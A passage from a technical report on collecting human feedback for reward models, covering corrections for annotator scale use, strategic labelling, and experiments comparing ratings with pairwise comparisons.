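The last two corrections would give the same numbers even if group 1 had reported its utilities honestly. Like Whitfill and Slocum's correction for income, they remove real differences in how strongly people feel along with the distortion.

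Harzing and colleagues warn that standardising can erase true differences between countries. They recommend it only when a questionnaire covers many different subjects, because a high mean over a few related questions may reflect a real opinion. A developer therefore has reason to standardise ratings only from annotators who have rated answers to many unrelated prompts.

Correcting for leniency is also less reliable when each reviewer scores only a few papers. Suppose all reviewers at a conference are equally lenient, and each scores three papers whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewers' mean scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.58. Subtracting each reviewer's mean therefore corrects for a difference in leniency that doesn't exist and adds error to every score. John Langford, programme chair of a machine learning conference in 2012,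 found that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful".

### Estimating each rater's habits

A more careful method corrects each rater only as far as the data justify. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and predicts person $j$'s rating of an answer as

$$s = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j,$$

where $r$ is the shared reward, $\beta_j$ is the person's offset and $\alpha_j$ is how much their rating rises with each point of reward. (This $\beta_j$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) Raj estimates both numbers from the person's own ratings, then moves them towards the population's average. The person's own estimate gets the weight

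$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V},$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much people really differ and $V$ is the sampling error in this person's estimate.

Suppose people's offsets vary with a standard deviation of 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the random error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 20. Someone has rated four answers an average of 20 points above the prediction. Then $\tau^2$ is 100 and $V$ is 400/4, also 100, so the method estimates that this person is 10 points lenient. After 16 ratings with the same average, the estimate would be 16 points.

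Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM, a public collection of feedback on AI answers with participants from 75 countries. Using one formula for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points on ratings held back for testing. The method reduced this to 23.3, a drop of 8.58%, and most of the gain came from the offsets. Predictions got worse for people with about three ratings and improved from five ratings onwards. Overall, they got worse for 28.1% of people. Raj warns that the method may pull its estimates for people from under-represented groups towards the average, because they often have few ratings.

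Age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained almost none of the differences. The only clear link, between gender and offset, accounted for 1.8% of the variation. So although surveys find different response styles in different countries, a developer can't correct PRISM's ratings just by knowing where people come from.

Raj's method predicts the rating each person would give, which isn't quite the same as removing differences in how people use the scale. Someone's ratings may rise slowly with the shared reward (a low slope) because they avoid the ends of the scale, because they care little, or because they like different answers from most people. Dividing by the slope would be right in the first case and wrong in the other two. Raj finds that slopes differ between people by far more than the random error in estimating them, so the differences are real, but this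 doesn't identify their cause. The method also leaves each person's order of answers unchanged as long as their slope is positive. It picked the preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs both with and without the correction.

### Separating quality from harshness

Exam boards have long used a statistical model that estimates the quality of each essay and the severity of each marker at the same time. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI answers. Leaving out a term for how demanding the criterion is, the many-facet Rasch model assumes

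$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = \theta - \rho - \tau_k,$$

where $\theta$ is the answer's quality, $\rho$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the rater's threshold for moving up to rating $k$. Suppose an answer's quality is 1 and a rater has a threshold of 0 for a 6. If the severity is 0 and the rater gives the answer either a 5 or a 6, it is a 6 about 73% of the time. If the severity is 2, this falls to 27%. Thresholds that differ between raters also allow for people who avoid the ends of the scale.

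The model needs different raters to score some of the same answers. If one team rates only Spanish answers and another only English ones, nobody can tell whether a team's low scores come from harsh raters or bad answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, with enough shared answers to link every rater to the rest.

A test of the correction used 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries in an OpenAI project on learning from human feedback. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several AI systems and human writers. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries.

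The new ranking might not be more accurate. Most raters judged summaries from all 19 sources for each article, so a harsh rater lowered every source's average by about the same amount. Harshness alone should therefore have had little effect on the ranking. But the researchers fitted the model to each source separately, because they couldn't estimate a joint version. This meant the same rater could be treated as harsh towards one source and lenient towards another, and it is hard to distinguish harshness towards one source from that source being worse. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

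More fundamentally, the model assumes that each answer has one true quality, which raters judge more or less severely. That makes sense for the accuracy of a summary, but the three groups want different answers, so the model would treat their disagreement about values as error.

For questions that do have a shared answer, the model requires each rater to be consistent, not raters to agree with each other. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that raters of different severity should give the same comment different ratings. Close agreement may reflect only a bias that the raters share.

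### Shared anchors

A developer can avoid guessing at people's habits by having everyone rate some of the same reference answers. Suppose everyone in case 2 values a flawless answer at 10 and a useless one at 0. Group 1 rates these references 6 and 5, so it uses only one point of the scale for the whole range of quality. Converting its ratings of 6, 5.1 and 5 to the full scale gives 10, 1 and 0, and A wins with its true average of 8.8. If group 1 had instead rated the references 10 and 0, its original ratings would have reflected its real opinions, and B should win.

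The method works only if each reference is worth the same to everyone. If group 1 dislikes the style of the supposedly flawless answer and values it at 5, it rates that answer 5.5. The conversion then turns the group's ratings for A, B and C into 20, 2 and 0, which doubles the group's influence.

Survey researchers often anchor ratings with vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. A developer could describe a chatbot that answers correctly but rudely and have people in every country rate it. This assumes that everyone pictures the same chatbot and that each person uses the scale the same way for vignettes as for real answers. The second assumption is safer if both are rated in the same question format, because *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* finds that people's response styles vary with the format.

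Anchors can also put people and AI judges on one scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses human ratings to estimate how hateful various comments are, then holds those values fixed and estimates only how severe each AI judge is. Every AI judge it tested called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did, though the gap tended to be smaller for more capable models. Replacing some annotators with an AI judge may therefore shift the ratings even if the judge orders the comments exactly as people do.

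### When nothing is known about the distortion

All these corrections assume something about how people distort their ratings. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that even without any such assumption, using the ratings can do better than keeping only each person's ranking. Many researchers had believed this was impossible.

They consider two papers and two reviewers, each randomly assigned a different paper to score. Each reviewer converts a paper's true quality into a score using an unknown function, which can be any increasing function. Neither reviewer compares the two papers, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than guess which is better.

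Picking the paper with the higher score isn't reliably better than guessing. Suppose all true qualities lie between 0 and 1, reviewer 1 reports them exactly, and reviewer 2 adds 1. Reviewer 2's paper always scores higher, so this rule is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no other rule without a random element beats guessing in every situation.

Their solution is to pick the paper with the higher score only with probability

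$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right),$$

where $g$ is the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 75% and a gap of 9 gives 95%. Other increasing functions of the gap would work too. Here is what happens with the same two reviewers when the papers' true qualities are 0.8 and 0.3.

| Who scores the better paper | Its score | The other paper's score | Chance of picking the better paper |
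|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Reviewer 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 80% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 57% of the time. It gives more weight to large gaps than to small ones, and the gap is larger when the lenient reviewer has the better paper.

This holds for any two reviewers. Write $f_1$ and $f_2$ for their functions, and $a$ and $b$ for the qualities of the better and the worse paper. The better paper's lead is $f_1(a) - f_2(b)$ under one assignment and $f_2(a) - f_1(b)$ under the other. The two leads add up to

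$$\big(f_1(a) - f_1(b)\big) + \big(f_2(a) - f_2(b)\big),$$

which is positive because both functions are increasing. So either the better paper leads both times, or it leads by more in one assignment than it trails by in the other. In both cases the rule is right more than half of the time.

Wang and Shah extend the result to more reviewers. If half of a crowd scores one item and half scores the other, their method pairs reviewers from the two halves, applies the rule to each pair and takes a majority vote. Comparing the halves' mean or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat guessing, however large the crowd. If each reviewer scores two of many items, a second method first builds a ranking from each reviewer's own ordering, then applies the rule to neighbouring items whose order is still undecided. When all true rankings are equally likely, this second method beats every method that uses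 only the orderings.

The gain may be tiny, though. If reviewer 2 added 100 instead of 1, the rule would be right only 50.002% of the time. A fixed scale prevents a shift that large, but the gain can be almost as small when reviewers keep all their scores within narrow, separate bands. The rule also does worse than trusting the higher score when the scores are accurate. If both reviewers had reported the true qualities of 0.8 and 0.3, it would pick the better paper only 67% of the time instead of always.

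The theorem also requires each reviewer's scores to agree with that reviewer's own ranking. Wang and Shah think this is reasonable for peer review but not for quick online tasks. The assumption is doubtful for chatbot answers too, since the HelpSteer2 annotators often preferred one of two answers that they had rated the same. On a scale with a few steps, such ties can reduce the guaranteed gain to zero. Because the theorem assumes that every item has one true quality, it doesn't show how to weigh group 1's strong preference for A against everyone else's mild preference for something else.

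### Deliberate exaggeration

People may distort their ratings on purpose as well as out of habit. Paid annotators who judge thousands of answers have little reason to do so deliberately, but communities have a reason when a developer invites them to shape a chatbot's values.

Suppose everyone in case 2 rates honestly at first, so A wins with an average of 8.8. Group 2 values B at 10 and A at 8, so it prefers B. If it rates A at 0 instead of 8, A's average falls to 6.0, below B's 6.15, and B wins. Group 2 gains 2 points of utility and group 1 loses 9. Group 1 can make A win again by rating B at 0, but group 3 also prefers B and can respond by rating A at 0 and B at 10. Once everyone uses only the ends of the scale, the ratings no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

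No formula can fix this completely. A rule is called strategyproof if nobody ever gains by misreporting. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a strategyproof rule has no random element and can select three or more outcomes, the same person always gets their favourite among those outcomes.

The theorem covers ratings as well as rankings. Suppose a rule selects A when you submit one set of ratings and B when you submit another, and both sets put the answers in the same strict order. If that order has A above B, anyone whose honest ratings are the second set does better by submitting the first. If it has B above A, anyone whose honest ratings are the first set does better by submitting the second. A strategyproof rule must therefore select the same answer for both sets, which means it uses only the order of the ratings and ignores the extra information that made them worth collecting.

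Medians partly protect against exaggeration. When group 2 lowers its rating of A from 8 to 0, A's median stays at 8. If people only want the collective rating of a single answer to be as close as possible to their own, they have no reason to lie when the median is used. But they can gain by lying when the medians decide which answer wins. In case 2, B and C tie with honest medians of 9. If group 3, which likes C best, rates B at 0 instead of 9, B's median drops to 1 and C wins, even though C has the lowest average utility of the three. The median also ranks A last even when everyone rates honestly, which is a serious drawback in this case.

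### Strategic labellers

Asking for comparisons instead of ratings doesn't remove the incentive. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model a labeller's reward for an answer as a weighted sum of the answer's features, and assume that a labeller can lie by answering comparisons as someone with different weights would.

In one of their examples, answer $a$ has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer $b$ has features (0.75, 0). Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their total reward is 1.0 from $a$ and 0.75 from $b$, so a method that maximises the total selects $a$. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and answers as if their own weights were (1, −1), the reported weights sum to (1, 0) and the method selects $b$. Labeller 1's reward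 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeller 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

With more labellers, a single liar can in the worst case do almost unlimited damage. But Kleine Buening and colleagues use a form of Gibbard's theorem to show that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward. For example, a method that always obeys one labeller does badly if that person wants the opposite of what everyone else wants.

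Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, leaves labellers little to gain by lying. It fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each labeller's comparisons by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), the usual way to fit such a model, and takes the median of the labellers' weights for each feature. If three labellers give a feature weights of 0, 1 and 1, and the first pretends that theirs is −1, the average falls from 0.67 to 0.33 but the median stays at 1. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then trains the language model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

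With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided that each labeller's comparisons cover the whole range of possible answers. The loss compared with the best average reward is at most roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The second term grows with the number of labellers, so adding labellers also requires many more comparisons from each one. Most preference datasets have far fewer comparisons per labeller than that.

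The method also assumes that the language model can adjust each feature independently, which it couldn't in the example with $a$ and $b$. Labeller 1 didn't care about the second feature, and lied about it only because the answer with less of it had more of the first. If a chatbot could make its answers as short and as accurate as anyone liked, nobody would need to lie about length to get accuracy.

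The bound on the loss also requires the median weight to approach the average weight as the crowd grows. Suppose 10% of students give information about the Pell Grant a weight of 10 and the other 90% give it −0.1. The average weight is 0.91, so a chatbot that maximises average reward should mention the grant. But the median stays at −0.1 even with more labellers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead count only which of two answers each person prefers, separately for every pair. If the model then gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes, people gain nothing by exaggerating, because voting against their favourite only makes it less likely. This method is equivalent to a random dictatorship. It can lose an arbitrarily large share of the best achievable welfare when a few people care strongly about one answer and the majority slightly prefers the other. In their data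 on kidneys, donated food, moral dilemmas and chatbot answers, the loss was limited.

They find that ordinary training on pooled comparisons has the same property if annotators choose without errors, their utilities are weighted sums of known features, and the training pairs match the choices that the model later faces. The model must also sample its answers from the fitted probabilities. If the developer uses a small penalty weight or best-of-$n$ sampling, the model nearly always gives the top-scoring answer instead, and annotators can again gain by moving a rival answer down their rankings.

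## Compare the formats on trained reward models

The experiments with taglines and piano notes compared people's judgements directly. But a reward model learns from thousands of judgements at once, and may average out the errors of one format better than those of the other.

### What a fair test requires

When a reward model trained on comparisons does better than one trained on ratings, the format is the reason only if nothing else important differed. Both models should learn from the same prompts and answers, and the same people should give both kinds of judgement directly, because comparisons derived from ratings are not always the ones people would have made. Wang and colleagues, who built the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset for a test of this kind, tried deriving comparisons from ratings and got poor Bradley–Terry models. They also argue that the labels must be reliable. On the hardest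 chat questions in the benchmark RewardBench, a small model trained on either of two popular datasets picked the better answer less than 55% of the time, which is too low for either format to show an advantage.

The two formats should also take the same annotator effort. Equal numbers of labels don't guarantee this, since an annotator has to read two answers to make one comparison. Finally, the measure of success should favour neither format. This is difficult because someone has to judge the trained models too, usually by rating or comparing their answers.

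### An early test with different annotators

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. For 500 pairs of these answers, thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs and could declare a tie. The table shows how often each combination of verdicts occurred, with three workers' judgements combined in each format.

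| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs that people judged. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 58%, but according to its tables, 58% is the figure for GPT-3.5, which also judged the answers.) Most of the differences were ties in one format and a winner in the other, which happened in 45% of all pairs. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2%.

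Much of this may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth worker's comparisons with the combined verdicts of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie. Scored the same way, the two formats in the table agree 63% of the time, so switching formats changed the verdict about as much as switching people did. The format may still have had some effect, because a combined verdict should be more stable than one worker's. Both figures are low, since random verdicts in the proportions of the table would score 56%.

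In another check, workers saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. The order of these ratings disagreed with the order of the separate ratings 58% of the time, so the use of numbers can't be the only reason the formats differ. Seeing the answers side by side may matter, or the labels may be noisy.

The researchers then trained reward models, using GPT-3.5's judgements because they had too few human ones. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. Crowdworkers judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, sometimes by comparing and sometimes by rating. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

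| How people judged the results | Gain from the model trained on comparisons | Gain from the model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| Ratings | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Each model did better when it was judged in the format it was trained on. A developer who ran only the first evaluation would have concluded that comparisons were twice as good as ratings.

The 0.7-point gap in the second row is too small to show that ratings were better, because with 553 instructions each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. But the experiment does show that a lead of 5.9 points under one kind of judging disappeared under the other. Ties explain some of this, because they count as half a win and workers' ratings produced more of them than their comparisons did, which pulls all the win rates towards 50%.

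The test also did not hold cost equal, because the comparisons cost \$600 and the ratings \$150. It used best-of-$n$ sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores within a prompt, so any useful information in the ratings about how much better one answer was had little chance to affect the result.

### A test with the same annotators

HelpSteer2-Preference comes closer to a fair test, because the same three to five people rated and then compared each pair of answers. Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench.

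One model learned the helpfulness ratings by regression. Others learned the comparisons, using three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. Write $\Delta$ for the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and $m$ for the stated strength: 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The losses are

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

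The first loss ignores the strength of the preference. The second, the margin loss, trains the model to leave a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. The third, the scaled loss, counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the data.

| Training | RewardBench overall | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
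| Bradley–Terry, ignoring strength | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Ratings scored 1.5 points higher than plain comparisons, but only 0.3 higher than comparisons with the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The scores fit that conclusion, although the margin loss also uses the stated preference strengths and did not raise the overall score. Plain comparisons did worse on hard chat questions and safety, but had the highest reasoning score in the table.

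Combining the formats gave the best result. Starting from the regression model and continuing with the scaled loss raised the score to 93.7. Exaggerating the second stage's changes to the model's weights raised it to 94.1, after a search through nearly thirty settings. In October 2024 this was the highest score among more than 140 models. Continuing with plain comparisons or the margin loss instead did not improve on regression alone. A gain of 0.7 points is small for a benchmark of this size, and the combined model was trained on more labels, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from mixing formats.

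The annotators always rated first, so their comparisons may partly repeat their ratings. That would make the formats look more alike than they are. The study also doesn't compare the formats' costs, since each person did both tasks in one sitting.

Strength made even less difference when Wang and colleagues trained a language model directly on the comparisons with DPO. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, plain DPO won 52.8% of the time and scaled DPO won 52.9%. Training with a form of reinforcement learning and the best reward model instead raised the win rate to 85.0%, so the training method mattered far more than using strength in this study.

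As in the Alpaca experiment, RewardBench favoured a model whose training resembled the test. Some of RewardBench's hard chat questions use human judgements as the correct answers, and others use GPT-4's. The strongest rival to the combined model, from the developer Skywork, had GPT-4 judgements in its training data. It was within 2.2 points of the combined model on the human-labelled questions but led by 11 to 19 points on those labelled by GPT-4.

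### Larger datasets and newer benchmarks

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have since released over 40,000 human comparisons covering coding, science and several languages. Reward models trained on them scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above earlier models. By June 2026, a Skywork model with only 8 billion parameters had scored 92.8 and 80.0 on the same benchmarks, according to *Skill-RM* (2026). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces a table in which a version trained on 40 million pairs scores 96.0 on RM-Bench.

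These scores show how well a reward model can do when trained on enough comparisons, but not whether 40 million ratings would have worked as well. They also depend heavily on the benchmark. A version of the Skywork model that came close to the top of RewardBench in 2024 averages only 67.6 on RM-Bench, and on the hardest pairs it picks the wrong answer more often than the right one.

All of these benchmarks test whether a reward model puts answers in the correct order. RewardBench 2, a harder successor, has 1,865 cases, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that nearly all of them contain one good answer and three bad ones. A reward model passes such a case if it scores the good answer highest, by any margin.

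Some newer work examines what the strength of a preference adds. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats "slightly better" and "much better" as ordered categories and learns the thresholds between them from the data, so it doesn't have to assume that "much better" is exactly three times as strong as "slightly better". *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) trained image generators on scored images. Replacing the scores with equally spaced ones in the same order made the results worse, so the gaps between scores contained useful information. But the scores came from a reward model, whose gaps are presumably more consistent than a person's.

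The evidence from human labels is weaker. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear. Using the stated strength improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four people improved it by 3.0 points.

However, agreement is a poor substitute for strength of preference when groups disagree. In case 2 of the three-group example, 60% of people slightly prefer B to A and 40% strongly prefer A. The low agreement would teach the reward model to keep the scores close, although A is better by 2.65 points on average.

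### Whether the data can show anything about groups

The tests so far treat annotators as interchangeable, and HelpSteer2-Preference also removes their disagreement. Wang and colleagues merged the three most similar judgements of each pair, discarded pairs where even those differed widely, and discarded another 22% where the merged judgement was neutral. This makes sense if disagreement is error, but if two groups of annotators want different things, it discards the pairs that would show the difference.

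The scaled loss could have been useful for such pairs. In case 2, suppose group 1 says that A is "much better" than B (3 points) and the other groups say that B is "slightly better" (1 point). Per hundred people, A gets 40 × 3 = 120 points and B gets 60, so A wins. In case 1, suppose group 1 slightly prefers A and the others strongly prefer B. B then wins by 180 to 40. Pooled graded comparisons can tell the two cases apart if "much better" means the same to every group. HelpSteer2-Preference can't test this, because training used one merged label per pair.

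Comparing how formats represent groups requires a dataset that records who gave each judgement and includes different people's judgements of the same answers. The table compares some well-known datasets.

| Dataset | What people did | Records who judged | Different people judged the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Scored answers on a sliding scale | Yes | Almost never |
| HelpSteer2 | Rated answers on five-point scales | No | Yes, but only combined ratings are public |
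| MultiPref | Made graded comparisons | Yes | Four people per pair |
| Community Alignment | Chose the best of four answers | Yes | At least ten people on 2,582 prompts |
| DICES | Judged the safety of conversations | Yes | About 123 people per item |

PRISM has the widest range of participants, but each person wrote their own prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports only 40 cases in which two or more people scored the same answer to the same prompt. In one of them, the scores were 1, 24 and 100. So when one participant's average score is lower than another's, we can't tell whether that person was harsher, had different values or just received worse answers.

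DICES has plenty of overlap but covers only safety. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), DICES annotators agreed little (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), and demographic characteristics explained little of the variation in their ratings. A developer who defines groups by age or country may therefore miss most of the disagreement.

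Neither rankings nor ratings can record a preference for an answer that people aren't shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gave 15,000 people in five countries a choice of answers that expressed different values, and preferences varied widely within every country. But when language models wrote sets of four answers in the usual way, most sets contained none with traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional one from 15% to 60%.

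They then tested whether models could learn such preferences from PRISM's prompts, using an AI judge to simulate people with particular values. Fine-tuning hardly shifted the model towards the intended values when it used PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 language models. When it used deliberately varied answers from a single model, the fine-tuned model beat the original about 70 to 90% of the time. They built Community Alignment from answers varied in this way, and it contains over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people.

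Its format can change which answer ranks first. Suppose the three groups choose their favourite answers, and a developer turns each choice into comparisons between the chosen answer and each rejected one. A then beats B by 40 to 35, and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first instead of B. Asking only for the best answer replaces the Borda count with plurality voting, which still doesn't distinguish case 1 from case 2.

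Two other datasets use both formats. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 graded comparisons for each of 500 pairs. Existing reward models' scores matched average human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about. Some of this gap is expected because an answer that some people rate 1 and others 5 has an average near the middle, and correlations fall when the averages lie close together. Fifty prompts are enough to test a general reward model but too few to train one.

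In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to a prompt, then rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. A little over 60% of the time, scores based on the ratings correctly predicted which of two new answers a person would rank higher. This is a useful test of whether ratings can predict rankings, but it doesn't show which format works better for the same task, because people ranked answers and rated criteria.

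### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref does allow a comparison between crowdworkers and experts, because two of each judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On another dataset, where one group consisted of the benchmark's creators, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5%.

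Jha also tried PRISM and HelpSteer2, but neither allows this comparison, for the reasons given in the table of datasets above.

But the 9.2% may not reflect a difference between experts and crowdworkers. If all four people came from the same population and each independently preferred the better answer 82% of the time, the two groups would still name opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where both experts agree with each other and both crowdworkers agree with each other. A better test would use all pairs on which the four people split two against two. If group membership makes no difference, the two experts should be on the same side in a third of these splits. A much higher share would be evidence of a real difference.

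When Jha used the judgements to rank six language models, both groups produced the same ranking. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, and most of the gaps between the six models were larger than that. But Jha estimates that switching groups would change the order of at least one pair in 28% of rankings of six models, 86% of rankings of ten and nearly all rankings of twenty.

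Jha suspects that a reward model would inherit the disagreement, because it learns from individual labels, but didn't train one. Jha did test three AI judges, and all of them agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 points more than with the experts. The format of the judge's output mattered more. When Jha asked one judge to give its verdict as a bare number instead of inside a short piece of structured text, the verdict stayed the same only 47% of the time.

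### Why accuracy can't reveal a loss of strength

In theory, plain comparisons lose information about how much people care, which matters when a few people care a great deal or when prompts differ in importance. The experiments on trained reward models mostly found small differences between the formats. These findings don't conflict with the theory, because the experiments measured how often a reward model puts two answers in the right order.

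Suppose a developer tests two reward models on new comparisons from the three groups, with every pair of answers equally common. One model ranks the answers B, C, A. The other ranks them A, B, C, which is the correct order of average utility in case 2.

| Ranking | Agrees on A and B | Agrees on B and C | Agrees on A and C | Accuracy | Average utility of its top answer, case 1 | Average utility of its top answer, case 2 |
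|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 60% | 75% | 60% | 65% | 9.1 | 6.15 |
| A, B, C | 40% | 75% | 40% | 52% | 4.0 | 8.8 |

The accuracies are the same in both cases because people make the same comparisons. So in case 2 the more accurate model picks the worse answer, and more test data wouldn't help.

The same thing happens with a single annotator. The earlier reward model that gave the medical prompt the stylistic prompt's gap, and vice versa, is 100% accurate, yet training on it makes dangerous medical answers more common.

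Measuring how well the model predicts the probability of each choice is a little better, because it tests the size of the gaps between rewards. But it compares those gaps with how often people choose each answer, so a model that penalizes a spelling mistake as much as a medical error could still pass.

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for images with a Bradley–Terry objective on a fixed scale. Because the objective always rewards a wider gap between scores, good images drifted towards the top of the scale and worse ones towards the bottom, even when the model already had them in the right order. They prevented the drift by no longer rewarding the gap once it reaches a set size, but this doesn't recover how much better people think one image is than another.

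Information about how strongly people prefer one response to another can still improve accuracy indirectly. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, so the developer can infer without asking that this person prefers B to C. Regression may have done well on RewardBench for this reason. If so, its higher benchmark score shows that preference strength helped the model learn the order of responses, but not that the gaps between the rewards it assigns are right.

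To test the gaps, a developer needs a measure of utility that wasn't used in training. Ratings held back from the same people would favour the model trained on ratings, and the coffee experiment couldn't check the ratings at all because it took them as the truth. The willingness-to-pay experiments used a better measure, asking people which of two whole models they preferred. For several groups, the developer could ask members of each to choose between lotteries over complete sets of answers, including some that are good for one group and bad for another. Those choices would show how much each group cares about one difference relative to another, but comparing the groups' utilities would still require a common unit.

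## Combine many comparisons with a few ratings

Plain comparisons can't measure several groups' preferences in a common unit. Ratings can, if people use the scale in similar ways. A developer can still collect mostly comparisons, which tend to order answers better, and add information about the strength of preferences only where the order doesn't settle the decision.

### Graded comparisons

The simplest addition is a label such as "slightly better" on each comparison. Developers sometimes collect these labels but ignore most of them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team recorded four grades of preference, merged the top two, and discarded all comparisons with the other two.

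Liu and colleagues instead turn each label into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, and train the reward model to minimise

$$-Z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. A clear win for the first answer counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a clear loss as 0. "Slightly better" might count as 0.75. Their one condition is that the labels are right on average. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, the average of $Z$ must be 0.6, whatever choice of labels the form offers.

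The loss is linear in $Z$, so all forms that meet this condition lead to the same reward model if the data are unlimited. Finer labels help only by reducing noise. In the 60% example, a form without ties produces a 1 60% of the time and a 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.24. If the form allows ties, people could choose a tie 80% of the time and a win 20%. The average is still 0.6, but the variance falls to 0.04. With five grades it can fall to 0.015.

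To test this, the researchers trained two small reward models on labels of different fineness and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama model (1 billion parameters) | Gemma model (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the formats differed by only about half a point. The researchers also converted a larger reward model's scores into labels that met the condition exactly, which human annotators' labels may not do.

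For a developer with several groups, it may be better if the labels don't meet this condition. In both cases of the three-group example, 40% of people prefer A to B, so labels that meet the condition average 0.4 in both and only help find the same Borda ranking faster. Graded comparisons can distinguish the cases, as they did with the scaled loss, only if the labels reflect strength of preference instead. If group 1's "much better" counts as 1 in case 2 and the other groups' "slightly better" for B counts as 0.25, the average is 0.55. This correctly favours A, but the labels violate the condition under which Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels help.

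In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Annotators would then be estimating how many people agree with them, so their labels would no longer record how strongly they prefer the answer themselves. The right percentage is also unclear. Their experiment used 80%, and a lay summary of the paper gives 60% as its example.

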